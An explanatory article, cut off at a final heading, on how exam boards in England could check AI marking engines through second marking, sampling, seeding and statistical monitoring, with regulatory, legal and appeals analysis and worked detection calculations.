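# Human oversight of AI exam marking: second marking and statistical monitoring

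## How exam marking is checked, and where people fit when AI marks first

Human oversight of AI exam marking means people checking, correcting or monitoring the marks that software gives to students' answers. The software, or marking engine, can be anything from a program that measures features of the writing to a large language model. Engines are already established in two large American tests, the Graduate Record Examination and the Test of English as a Foreign Language, according to Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper published in January 2026 by Ofqual, England's exam regulator. Ofqual does not currently accept an engine as sole marker, meaning that an engine's mark cannot stand unless a person has also marked the work. Williamson nevertheless considered what people might do if an engine marked first. They could re-mark every script (one student's answer or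 set of answers), re-mark some scripts, or monitor the statistics of the scores without re-marking any. Williamson left the regulator with the open question of how much of this would be enough.

### One essay under each design

Suppose an AI engine gives a sixteen-year-old's English exam essay 3 out of 6. An experienced examiner would have given it 5 because the argument is good. The engine gave too much weight to the spelling. Whether anyone discovers the error depends on how the marking system is designed.

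Second-marking every script ensures that a person reads each essay. Suppose the engine gives an essay 3. In blind marking, the second marker cannot see that mark and might give 5, so the exam board has to settle a gap of two marks. It could keep the human mark, average the two, or call in another examiner. It needs a rule for this before marking starts, because the rule determines the student's final mark. In sighted marking, the second marker sees the 3 and may well give 3 or 4. Williamson lists this pull towards the first mark, known as anchoring, among the risks of full human review, along with uncritical checking, and adds that full review brings no gain in efficiency. A board would still learn a great deal about its engine from reviewing every script.

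Second-marking a random sample costs less. If people second-mark one script in ten, any given script has a 90% chance of not being read by a person. The sample is used to estimate how often and how badly the engine errs across all the scripts, so it helps the other students only indirectly. If the sample shows that the engine marks poor spellers down, for example, the board can go back to the remaining scripts. Deciding how many of them to re-mark is difficult. Williamson asks whether one inappropriate mark that nobody can explain would oblige the board to have people re-mark everything. With a good explanation, the board could re-mark only the affected scripts, but it would then have judged those students by slightly different criteria from everyone else.

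With a targeted sample, people read the scripts that look risky. A routing rule sends a script to a human marker if, for instance, the engine flags its mark as low-confidence, the script is blank, copied or off topic, or the result is close to a cut score (the mark that separates one grade from the next). Our essay gets a human reader only if it trips one of these rules, and it may well not, since an engine can attach high confidence to a wrong mark. Language models are a particular worry because the probability a model attaches to its next word measures how likely that word is to follow, not how likely the mark is to be right. A targeted sample also gives a poor estimate of the engine's overall accuracy, because the board chose the scripts for being unusual.

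Universities already combine the two kinds of sample when they check human markers. The University of Oxford's *Guidance on Moderated Marking* (2025) suggests sampling all fails, work at each borderline, and at least 10% of each first marker's allocation across the full range of achievement, with a minimum of five pieces and a maximum of 50. If the moderator finds discrepancies, the sample expands to include every piece of work. Oxford does not let examiners change an individual mark until a moderator has reviewed all the marks, so that no student gains or loses by being in the sample.

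Under distribution monitoring alone, no person marks any script a second time. Analysts track the average mark, the spread, and statistics for each question, and they investigate when a figure moves. Giving one essay two marks too few will not move these figures, but doing the same to ten thousand essays might, particularly if the engine had begun to drift, meaning that it gradually marked work of the same quality more harshly. Williamson asks whether expert monitoring of this kind would count as human review of the marking.

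A person can also mark first, with the engine as the check. The examiner gives the essay 5, the engine independently gives it 3, and the gap sends the script to a second examiner, who confirms the 5. The engine has made the same mistake as before, but here it takes up a few minutes of an examiner's time and doesn't affect the student's mark. This design misses scripts on which the examiner and the engine make the same error. A board could also use the gaps to identify examiners who need more training. In hybrid designs, the board averages the two marks, or has the engine apply some of the marking criteria and people the rest. Ofqual openly supports research into AI as a check on human marking.

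### How England checks human marking now

In summer 2025, over 1.3 million students took GCSEs (the exams at sixteen) or AS and A levels (the exams that follow), producing more than 17 million scripts (Ofqual, 2025). Exam boards filled around 73,000 examiner contracts to mark them, an average of some 230 scripts each. Second marking a 10% sample would mean marking 1.7 million scripts again, equivalent to about 7,300 contracts if a second marking takes as long as a first.

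Exam boards do not currently mark every script twice. Williamson says this is not considered efficient or feasible in the short window between exams and results, so most scripts get only one human mark. Boards mainly check the markers.

Marking begins with the mark scheme, which sets out how examiners should award marks. Some schemes specify a single right answer, some list points that each earn credit, and some describe levels of performance and leave the examiner to judge which description fits best. Examiners then train on the scheme in a process called standardisation. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), they must show that they can mark a sample of real answers to the required standard before they can start live marking.

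Most boards use seeding to check on-screen marking while it is under way. Senior examiners choose a set of answers in advance and agree a mark for each, and the system mixes these "seeds" unannounced into each examiner's live work. Examiners whose marks differ from the agreed ones by more than a set tolerance may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking, and the board may review their earlier marking. The mark an examiner gives a seed does not count towards the student's result, according to Ofqual's study *Marking consistency metrics* (2016). Some boards seed single questions, while others seed only whole scripts.

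Examiners who mark on paper send samples of their marking to a senior colleague. Ofqual says the board may adjust the marks of an examiner who is consistently too harsh or too lenient, but it stops an inconsistent examiner and reviews the work they have already marked. This distinction also matters for AI marking engines, because a uniformly harsh engine is much easier to correct than an erratic one.

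Coursework that teachers mark goes through moderation, in which the exam board checks a sample from each school and adjusts the school's marks if they are too strict or too generous. Such checks can fail without anyone noticing. Kenney (2026), in *Pearson fined over 14-year failure to spot marking check issue*, reported that in 2011 the exam board Pearson changed an automated check on its moderators. The change was meant to be temporary but stayed in place until a complaint revealed it in 2025, and Pearson could not determine whether it had affected any students.

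The last check, a review of marking after results, depends on somebody suspecting an error. A school can request a review but needs the student's consent and, according to *Background info for reviews of marking and moderation*, must apply separately for each exam or piece of coursework. Only private candidates can apply for themselves.

Where boards now divide a paper by question, many examiners mark each student's work, so one harsh marker affects only a few of that student's marks. A single AI engine marking the whole paper would remove this protection. If it penalised something about a student's writing, it could do so in every answer.

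How much a board can learn by checking an engine depends on the type. A feature-based engine combines measured properties of the text, such as vocabulary, into a mark, using weights learned from scripts that people have marked. Experts can trace how it reached a mark. It also gives the same script the same mark every time, so running the seeds through it once, before marking, would show nearly everything they can. Neural networks trained on human marks are harder to explain, and those built by adapting a language model may not repeat their marks exactly. Both kinds usually need human-marked scripts for each new question, which is a serious obstacle in England, where boards write new questions for each session and rarely try them out first. A prompted language model instead works from the mark scheme and perhaps a few examples. But it can mark the same essay differently on two occasions, its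 provider can update it without notice, and the reasons it gives may not reflect how it produced the mark. Seeding such an engine throughout the marking period, as boards do with people, would make good sense.

Handwriting complicates all three. Most English scripts are handwritten and scanned, so software must transcribe them before an engine can mark them. Williamson warns that a language model may "correct" what it takes to be errors when transcribing. To catch that, a second marker would have to read the scan rather than the transcript.

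### Measuring agreement

When engine and human marks exist for the same scripts, a board can track how closely they match, which is agreement monitoring. Three measures do most of the work. Write $e_i$ for the engine's mark on script $i$, $h_i$ for the human's, and $n$ for the number of scripts. Exact agreement is the share of scripts on which the two marks are identical:

$$\text{Exact agreement} = \frac{\text{number of scripts with } e_i = h_i}{n}$$

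Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, squares each difference, so that a gap of two marks counts four times as much as a gap of one. It then compares the average with what chance would produce if every engine mark were paired with every human mark:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (e_i - h_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \sum_j (e_i - h_j)^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The standardised mean difference, or SMD, ignores individual scripts and asks whether one marker is more generous on average, relative to the spread of the marks ($s_e$ and $s_h$ are the two standard deviations):

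$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{e} - \bar{h}}{\sqrt{(s_e^2 + s_h^2)/2}}$$

Here are ten invented scripts, marked out of 6. Script 7 is the essay with the bad spelling.

| Script | Human | Engine | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | +1 | 1 |
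| 9 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The marks match on six of the ten scripts, so exact agreement is 60%. The squared differences add up to 7, an average of 0.7 per script. The average over all 100 possible pairings of an engine mark with a human mark is 2.46, so QWK is 1 − 0.7/2.46, or 0.72. The engine's average mark is 3.4 and the human's is 3.3, with variances of 0.84 and 1.61. Dividing the difference in averages by the square root of the average variance gives an SMD of 0.1/1.11, or 0.09.

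If the engine had given script 7 the correct mark of 5, exact agreement would rise to 70% and QWK to 0.89, but the SMD would worsen from 0.09 to 0.26. The engine's other three errors are all one mark too generous, and the harsh mark on script 7 had been offsetting them. Although it was the worst mark in the batch, it would have reassured anyone monitoring only the averages.

### The human mark is not the truth either

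All three measures treat the human mark as the standard, which is questionable for essays. Unlike a question with one right answer, an essay may have several legitimate marks, and boards call the one their senior examiners settled on the "definitive" mark. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports from Ofqual's 2016 study of seeds that an examiner had a 95% chance of matching the definitive mark on a physics question and a 50% chance on an English one. Next to 50%, 60% does not look so bad, although exact agreement also depends on how many marks a question carries.

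These disagreements affect students' grades. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* reported research in 2026 suggesting that many thousands of those pupils could have passed if senior examiners had awarded their grades. Discussing earlier figures, Tes pointed out that some students also get a pass that a senior examiner would have refused. Tes also reported Ofqual's reply that the chance of a grade being within one grade of the definitive grade was above 0.95 in every qualification it had studied. Ofqual's 2018 update of *Marking consistency metrics* found that consistency was roughly stable between 2013 and 2017, with some indication that it was similar to that in other countries. Sherwood notes in *Exam marking consistency* that Ofqual has published the reliability of grades by subject only once, for 14 subjects, in November 2018.

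An engine may disagree with examiners no more often than they disagree with each other and still mark less well than they do. Williamson cites guidance from the American testing organisation ETS on why the two kinds of disagreement differ. Two examiners disagree because of individual quirks, which vary from one examiner to the next. An engine's disagreements with an examiner reflect that examiner's quirks, but may also reflect a systematic bias, such as marking down every weak speller in the country. A board cannot separate the two with only one human mark per script. It needs a second, independent human mark on at least some scripts, so that it can see whether the engine disagrees with examiners on the same scripts where examiners disagree with each other.

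## What rules, arguments and public opinion require of human involvement

Ofqual has refused to accept AI as a sole marker since at least September 2023, when it wrote to every awarding organisation (the exam boards and other bodies that issue regulated qualifications) to confirm the rule. Ofqual (2024) gave two reasons. The first is that marking decisions must involve human judgement, which an engine working alone does not supply. The second is that sole marking by AI could be unfair to students, because engines can be biased or inaccurate and it is hard to see how they award marks. Better engines might resolve the concern about unfairness, but the requirement for human judgement would still rule out sole marking by AI unless the rules changed.

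The requirement for human judgement comes from the conditions that every awarding organisation must follow. Assessors must understand the marking criteria and apply them accurately and consistently, according to Ofqual's *Online standardisation of assessors*. Ofqual's *Section J* defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Gateway Qualifications, an awarding body, concludes in a notice to its colleges, *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, that an assessor must be a person able to make judgements, and it also applies this rule to work that colleges mark themselves.

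The wording is less clear than that suggests, because elsewhere in *Section J* "person" includes companies and other bodies. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exam board is the assessor and the engine only its tool, but Ofqual's insistence on human judgement rules out that reading. The phrase "sole marker" is harder to interpret. Someone who reviews an engine's marks is doing an assessor's job, but the definition doesn't say how many marks people must review before the engine stops being the sole marker. In Williamson, the forbidden use is AI as the sole mechanism for determining "a student's mark", which suggests, if read literally, that the rule applies to each student separately. If people second-mark one script in ten, the engine alone has determined the marks of the other nine students.

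Ofqual also requires boards to take account of all the admissible evidence in a student's work, which makes statistical monitoring difficult to defend. Williamson points out that an opaque engine might base its mark on the first half of an answer and ignore the rest, and that nobody could rule this out without further investigation. Score statistics don't show whether this has happened, whereas a second marker who reads the whole script can take account of all the evidence in it.

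The ban does not cover all marking software. Ofqual's 2024 paper treats AI as technology that can adapt beyond its original purpose and make decisions without a person. It does not count computer marking that follows a grid set by human experts as AI. A feature-based engine is hard to classify under this definition because its weights may stay fixed during use, but it learned them from human marks instead of having experts set them.

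Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes AI as promising for checking human marking and training new markers, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. That assessment, from January 2026, may become outdated sooner than the requirement for human judgement. Ofqual issued a revised version of its policy paper on 16 July 2026, which boards should consult before relying on the 2024 text.

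### Verifying each mark or overseeing the system

Williamson describes two very different ideas of what human accountability would involve if Ofqual allowed an engine to mark first. Schneider and colleagues, writing in 2023 about short-answer questions, say that a person should verify the automated scores, and they accept that this would "significantly" reduce the system's efficiency. They also want people to mark some answers to each new question, because an engine that did well on earlier questions may do badly on a new one. They call this a major hurdle, and English boards would face it in every session.

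Cardwell and colleagues (2024) describe a much lighter arrangement, used for the Duolingo English Test, in which experts monitor statistics on the questions and the automated scores. This does not directly contradict Schneider and colleagues, who are saying what ought to happen rather than describing how a testing programme works.

Williamson does not choose between them. Casabianca and colleagues (2024) also leave open the minimum human involvement a high-stakes exam needs, though they are asking what it takes to show that the marks are valid. Bennett and Zhang took an intermediate position in 2015. They argued that testing organisations should keep trained human markers in the process, because people can understand what they read, unless a broad base of evidence justifies automated scoring alone.

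### Reasons for one student, or a sound process for all

The argument for second-marking every script is that a person must read each answer to be able to explain its mark. A student who misses a grade can reasonably ask why their answer got 3 and not 5, and a satisfactory reply has to be about that answer. A large language model cannot be relied on to give one. Naismith and colleagues (2023) warned that GPT-4's explanations may rationalise marks that it gave on other, biased grounds. A person who has read the answer can point to a passage, cite the mark scheme and respond to a follow-up question.

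The last step of this argument is weak, because the board could find someone to read a script after the student has asked for reasons. Williamson notes an ongoing debate over whether people should review all automated decisions or only the contested ones. The argument justifies reading every script in advance only if students are also owed a mark that somebody has already judged to be right, whether or not they ask. That premise is plausible, since students have little means of knowing that a mark is wrong. Another problem is that a second marker can explain only their own mark. If the board reports the engine's mark, or an average of the two, nobody can fully explain the mark the student received.

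The case for monitoring starts with the exam boards, which Ofqual says are responsible for marking GCSEs and A levels. Boards already vouch for most marks without a second person checking the script, because they have trained and monitored the examiner. If accountability for human marking means that a responsible institution runs a process it can defend and correct, the same standard should be enough for a marking engine, which the board can test, monitor and switch off.

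This argument weighs against requiring two people to read every script, but it gives little support to monitoring score statistics alone. Monitoring an engine the way examiners are monitored would mean seeding it and second-marking samples of its work. Distribution monitoring doesn't compare the engine's marks with human marks, so a board that relied on it alone would be checking its engine less closely than it now checks its examiners. The claim that the institution alone is accountable is also overstated. Williamson observes that people see the examiner as holding authority and sharing accountability with the board. Without an examiner, a board would need to say who is accountable for the engine's marks.

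Both arguments are harder to defend when an answer is unusual but good. Suppose an English question asks how a writer makes a storm frightening, and the mark scheme lists comments on violent verbs and short sentences. One student argues instead that the narrator's calm description makes the storm frightening, and supports the point well. An experienced examiner would give this answer 5 out of 6, but the engine gives it 2 because it finds few of the listed points.

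If people second-mark every script blind, someone reads the answer, and the board has to look again because the two marks differ by three. In sighted marking, the outcome depends on whether the second marker trusts their own reading over the engine's mark. A random sample will probably miss the answer. Even if it doesn't, the board may record an isolated discrepancy and see no fault in the engine, because few other students wrote anything similar. Targeted sampling may also miss the answer, even though it should work best on unusual work, because the length and vocabulary are normal and the engine may not flag the unusual argument. Distribution monitoring has no realistic chance of finding the error.

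Second marking works best here, though its advantage over current practice is smaller than it looks. Today one examiner would mark the answer, and a tired or rigid one might also give it 2. But examiners have a way to reach the right mark. Williamson summarises research by Suto and Greatorex, which found that examiners can match a conventional answer against the mark scheme but may need to scrutinise or evaluate a "long or unexpected" one. An engine that cannot recognise the argument may mark down everyone who makes it, whereas a rigid examiner affects only the students they happen to mark.

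Despite all this, an engine that marks ordinary answers more consistently might produce fairer results overall, as a defender of monitoring could argue. But the board would then be putting its most original students at a disadvantage for the sake of the overall result, and it should say so openly.

### Is an examiner's judgement any easier to explain?

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) questioned the demand for reasons because nobody can give a complete and faithful account of how they reached a decision. An examiner's explanation may therefore be a rationalisation too. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that AI already meets the human standard of transparency in some respects, and that critics who ask for more are holding it to an unrealistically high standard.

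Maclure (2021) replied that this compares an AI system with the wrong thing. An individual judge may be biased or inconsistent, but judges reason within institutions that exist partly to counteract such limitations. Williamson sees a clear parallel in exam marking, where boards train, standardise and monitor examiners because they know that examiners are fallible. If the parallel holds, the fallibility of one examiner is no reason to be lenient with AI. Adams (2023) added that people can make sense of human decisions because they know the social norms behind them, even when the decision-maker cannot explain the decision. For example, an English teacher can usually read an essay and see why an examiner gave it 5 marks.

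Maclure's reply refutes the claim that an engine need only be as transparent as a single examiner, but it doesn't establish that a person must read every script. If institutions do much of the work of correcting examiners' errors, a board could in principle build similar institutions around an engine. These would have to suit an engine's faults, whereas standardisation meetings assume that markers can discuss a mark scheme and then change how they apply it. Settling the dispute therefore requires finding out which of an engine's errors a given set of checks would catch.

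### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems for evaluating learning outcomes as high-risk. It does not govern exams in England, although it could apply to English exam boards that sell qualifications in the EU. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and organisations that use them must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk and to how autonomously the system works.

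None of this requires anyone to re-mark every script. For some uses of remote biometric identification, the Act requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The legislators did not require anything similar for exams. But an overseer who sees only national averages would struggle to override a wrong mark, because they wouldn't know which mark was wrong. The most natural reading is that some people must look at some scripts and have the power to change marks.

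An engine that only checks marks people have already given might fall outside the high-risk rules, because the Act exempts some systems that detect departures from earlier patterns of human decisions and do not replace those decisions without proper human review. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so boards need to check the date in the current text.

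The relevant UK law is data protection law, which applies because exam answers are personal data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the earlier provisions on automated decisions with new ones, in force since February 2026. A decision is now "based solely on automated processing" if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The main protections apply when such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, which a GCSE or A-level result can easily have.

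The old law generally prohibited significant decisions of this kind, with exceptions, but the new law allows most of them with safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits apply when a decision relies on sensitive data such as a person's health or religion, which could complicate the marking of exam essays, since students write about both. Even so, data law now permits much of what Ofqual forbids, so a board that used an engine as sole marker could comply with data law and still break Ofqual's conditions.

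Senior examiners help to set the grade boundaries, which boards might cite as human involvement in every result, but in doing so they do not decide any particular student's mark. Tjong Tjin Tai (2022), a legal researcher whom Williamson cites, offers a stricter test, under which AI is the decision-maker whenever its output takes effect automatically, even if a person approves it without challenge. The designs compare as follows under this test.

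| Design | Has a student had a decision without meaningful human involvement? |
|---|---|
| People second-mark every script, blind | No, provided the human mark can change the result |
| People second-mark every script, sighted | No if they reassess the work; probably yes if they wave the engine's mark through |
| People second-mark a random sample | Yes, for every student outside the sample |
| People second-mark a targeted sample | Yes, for every student whose script no rule sent to a person |
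| Analysts monitor score statistics only | Yes, for every student |
| A person marks first and the engine checks | No |

Sampled students do not get a human decision if the board uses the human marks only to estimate the engine's accuracy and reports the engine's mark regardless. If a sample exposes a fault and people then re-mark the whole batch, every student in that batch does get one. The 2025 Act lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so the answers in the table could change.

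### How appeals would change

The right to challenge a mark matters more if most students have no human marker. Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs in January 2026 that it is a principle of natural justice that a student who disputes a grade can ask "a different human being" to look at the work (Education Committee, *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation*, 2026). If an engine were the sole marker, the reviewer would be the first human being to look at it.

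Bauckham also asked whether one overturned mark would mean that all the other candidates' marks were wrong too, including those of candidates who had not asked for a review. An engine's mistake could cast doubt on the entire national entry, compared with a few hundred scripts for an examiner's mistake.

A review is also a weaker check than a second marking. Ofqual's *GCE qualification level guidance* helps boards to determine whether there has been a marking error, which Ofqual's rules define as a mark that could not reasonably have been given. A reviewer must leave a reasonable mark unchanged, even if they would have preferred a different one. Blind second marking would expose the two-mark gap on the badly spelt essay, but a review might leave the engine's 3 in place if that mark is reasonable. Ofqual's rules also treat an unreasonable exercise of academic judgement as a marking error. It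 is unclear how a board would apply that to software that exercises no academic judgement.

Data law gives the right to human intervention to the student, but at present schools request reviews and most students cannot apply for themselves. A board that used an engine as sole marker would probably have to let students apply directly. It would also have to tell them whom to hold responsible. Bauckham (2026), in *Ofqual boss*, wrote that even a technically perfect marking system would fail the test of public trust if people did not know who was responsible when something went wrong.

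Universities that use AI marking risk losing a defence against student complaints. The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles student complaints in England and Wales, from considering a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement. A student can complain that the university broke its own procedures, but not that an essay deserved a higher mark. Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that this protection depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. The adjudicator defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, and a judgement does not qualify merely because an academic made it. The adjudicator can investigate who or what decided a mark, because that is a question of fact.

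In a July 2025 case that comes close to the issue, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the university denied it. The adjudicator found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of how they had marked the work than to the output of an AI-detection tool. Dickinson argues that a marker whose university has made AI part of the process would give a different account.

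This is a commentator's prediction, and the adjudicator could take a more generous view of academics who approve an engine's marks. But the reasoning is persuasive, particularly where academics read only a sample of the essays. A student whose essay no academic had read could argue that there was no academic judgement to protect. An academic who read the essay and marked it blind would be in a much stronger position than one who signed off a list of marks. Wonkhe adds that a first pass by AI saves time only if the academic doesn't redo the thinking, in which case the judgement is no longer the academic's own.

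### What students and the public want

Exam boards have to choose a specific form of human oversight, but claims about public opinion tend to be vaguer. Busby (2024) reported that Bauckham told MPs it was "imperative" for a human to oversee marking because the public still wanted this. "Oversee" could mean anything from re-marking every script to monitoring average marks.

Williamson argues that students can form legitimate expectations from explicit promises or established practice, and that they currently expect experts who understand their work to mark it. The changes to grading during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021 showed how strongly people can react when the terms of an exam system change. A one-in-ten sample would not meet this expectation for nine students in ten. But an expectation based on established practice can change with that practice, so it is a better argument for careful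 notice and consultation than for a permanent ban.

Surveys could show how much change people would accept if they included questions about it. Dickinson writes in Wonkhe that students tend to be "vehemently opposed" when asked whether academics should be able to use AI in marking. He gives no figures and sets the finding aside, partly because students aren't told what sort of marking is meant or whether people will be involved at any stage. A student who answers no may be picturing AI that marks without people, and might welcome AI that double-checks an examiner. Williamson cites research on attitudes to AI more generally, which finds that people's views depend on the precise context, how useful and trustworthy the AI seems, and the risks.

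A better survey would include separate questions about each design and information on how often examiners disagree with each other. Without that information, many respondents will compare the engine with an imagined examiner who is always right.

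## What samples and score statistics can detect: the calculations

Before marking any scripts, an exam board can calculate much of what a checking design would catch. Whether the design catches a fault depends mainly on how many essays the fault affects and how much it changes each mark.

These calculations use an invented exam. Half a million students each write one essay, which an engine marks from 0 to 7. The average mark is 4, the standard deviation is 1.6, and students need a 4 to pass. A human takes five minutes to mark an essay. Second markers work blind and always give the right mark. Assuming they are always right makes every design that relies on them look better than it would be in practice.

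### A thousand essays that each lose four marks

Suppose the software that transcribes handwriting drops the second page of 1,000 essays, and the engine gives each of them 4 marks too few. The students lose 4,000 marks in total, so the average falls by 4,000/500,000, or 0.008. Dividing by the standard deviation gives an SMD of 0.005. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) reports that testing programmes widely accept an SMD below 0.15 and a QWK of at least 0.70. Those limits apply to engine and human marks on the same scripts, but a board without human marks could use the SMD limit to compare this year's average with last year's. All 1,000 students have wrongly failed, since an essay can only lose 4 marks if it deserved at least 4, but the average would have to fall thirty times as far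 to reach that limit.

A more sensitive alarm would not help much. With half a million essays, the standard error of the average (its typical chance variation) is only 0.0023, so a fall of 0.008 would be statistically significant. But differences between one year's students and the next's almost certainly shift the average by more than 0.008 of a mark, so an alarm set to detect such a small fall would go off nearly every year.

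A 10% random sample means second-marking 50,000 essays, about 100 of them damaged. Correcting those leaves about 900 students with the wrong result. Even with 100 examples in its sample, the board may not notice the fault if it looks only at overall agreement. If the engine normally matches the human mark on 80% of essays, the fault lowers that figure by at most 0.2 percentage points, because it affects 0.2% of essays. The sampling error on 50,000 essays is larger, at about 0.35 points either way. QWK falls by only about 0.006.

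To find the other 900, the board needs a rule requiring it to look for the cause of each large discrepancy. Someone who looked at a few of the 100 essays would soon see that the transcripts stop at the end of the first page, and the board could then search all 500,000 transcripts for the same fault. The damaged essays are easier to spot if the engine's marks are usually close to human marks. If the ordinary differences between engine and human marks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 mark, only about 12 essays in the sample will be 4 or more marks too low by chance. With a standard deviation of 1.5 marks, there will be about 490, and the damaged essays will be much harder to pick out.

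Statistics can also flag individual students for checking. Allalouf, Gutentag and Baumer (2017), in *Quality Control for Scoring Tests Administered in Continuous Mode*, recommend looking each week for test takers with extreme gaps between their subscores, and for people who retake a test and do much better or worse than before. A board could do something similar by comparing each student's essay mark with their mark on the rest of the paper. If the two have a correlation of 0.6, essay marks will typically differ by about 1.3 marks from what the rest of the paper predicts. If the board sends people every essay at least 3.2 marks below its predicted mark, they will read about 3,100 undamaged essays and roughly 500 of the damaged ones. That takes 300 hours and finds half the errors, while the 10% random sample takes 4,200 hours and finds a tenth of them.

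These figures depend on the correlation and assume that marks are normally distributed, and real marks may well produce more false alarms. The check also fails if the fault has affected the rest of the paper. Even so, a board that already has several marks for each student would waste information by monitoring only averages.

### A fault in twenty essays

Now suppose the fault affects just 20 essays, perhaps because one school's students wrote in an unusual format. Nothing will show up in the averages. In a 10% random sample, each essay has a 90% chance of going unread, so the chance of missing all 20 is

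$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

The 88% chance of catching at least one affected essay includes a 27% chance of catching exactly one, which might look like an isolated mistake. The board has only a 61% chance of catching two or more, which would give it some reason to suspect a pattern. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, it would need to second-mark about 14% of all essays, which would take about 5,800 hours. A 30% random sample would almost certainly include at least one.

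### How many scripts an estimate needs

Estimating the engine's overall accuracy takes far fewer scripts than finding rare faults. If a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen scripts have matching marks, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80% agreement, a sample of 500 scripts gives a margin of error of plus or minus 3.5 percentage points and takes about 42 hours to mark. A sample of 1,000 gives 2.5 points and takes about 83 hours. The margin for 500 scripts is about the same whether the exam has 20,000 entries or 500,000. Testing organisations use samples of this size. Casabianca and colleagues analysed an English test for schoolchildren in which a random 568 of the 11,532 test takers had two human marks.

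A board that wants to know whether its engine is fair to a particular group needs a larger sample. If 5% of students have a certain disability, a sample of 500 will include about 25 of them, and the margin of error for that group is nearly 16 points. A 10% sample would include 2,500 scripts from the group, with a margin of 1.6 points. A large random sample is therefore easier to justify for checking groups of students than for measuring national accuracy.

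A sample with no errors only sets an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ scripts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons whose patients had not yet had a particular complication. The approximation works for samples of more than 30. A board that finds no gross errors in 1,000 random essays can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%, which allows for up to 1,500 gross errors among 500,000 essays. If 1,000 of those 500,000 essays were damaged, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 14% chance of containing none of them.

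Precise figures can also mislead if they measure the wrong thing. Casabianca and colleagues found a test question on which the engine had a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, both comfortably acceptable, but did badly on a measure of how well it predicted the average mark a script would get from many human markers. Calculating that measure requires more than one human mark on at least some scripts.

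### A small change to every essay

Distribution monitoring is better suited to drift. If the engine starts giving every essay an extra 0.3 of a mark, the SMD is 0.3/1.6, or 0.19, which is above the usual limit of 0.15. About 37,000 students who should have failed will pass. Drift just below the limit can still produce nearly 30,000 undeserved passes, because an SMD of 0.15 corresponds to 0.24 of a mark. The limit is a convention, and a board should check what it means for its own results before adopting it.

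Analysts can use a control chart to detect a change while marking is still going on. Allalouf and colleagues recommend the standard type, the Shewhart chart, for tracking scores over time. It plots a statistic, such as the average mark, for each batch, with a centre line at the expected value and a limit on either side. SAS's *Characteristics of Shewhart Charts* gives the usual limits as three standard errors from the centre line. If nothing has changed and the averages follow a normal distribution, about 27 points in 10,000 will fall outside these limits, according to *What are Control Charts?* from NIST, the US standards institute. Points inside the limits can still indicate a problem if they form a pattern, such as a long run above the centre line.

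Suppose the engine marks the essays in 100 batches of 5,000. If the board shuffles the scripts first, each batch is a random selection of students, and its average has a standard error of 1.6/√5,000, or 0.023. The limits are then 3.93 and 4.07. If the engine starts adding 0.3 of a mark halfway through the marking, the average of the first affected batch will almost certainly exceed the upper limit.

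Without shuffling, the chart can take much longer to detect small changes. Scripts from the same school arrive together and schools differ, so the batch averages might have a standard deviation of 0.1, which moves the limits out to 3.7 and 4.3. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* calculates that a Shewhart chart takes an average of 44 points to detect a shift of one standard deviation, which here is 0.1 of a mark. The engine would have marked nearly 220,000 essays by then.

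A cumulative-sum chart detects small, lasting shifts sooner because it adds up the deviations. For each batch, analysts work out how many standard deviations $y_i$ the average is above its expected value, subtract an allowance $k$, and add the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

$$C_i = \max(0,\; C_{i-1} + y_i - k)$$

A matching total tracks falls. With the common settings of $k = 0.5$ and an alarm at 5, a shift of one standard deviation adds about 0.5 to the total with each batch, so the alarm goes off after about ten batches (the chapter's exact figure is 10.4). The chart also gives fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart, but it takes slightly longer to detect very large shifts, so analysts often run both.

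Detection also depends on how the 1,000 damaged essays are spread across batches. If they are scattered evenly, no chart of averages will show them. But if they are all in one batch of 5,000, because the transcription software failed for an afternoon, that batch's average will fall by 0.8 and either chart will show the drop at once.

### Telling drift from a change in the students

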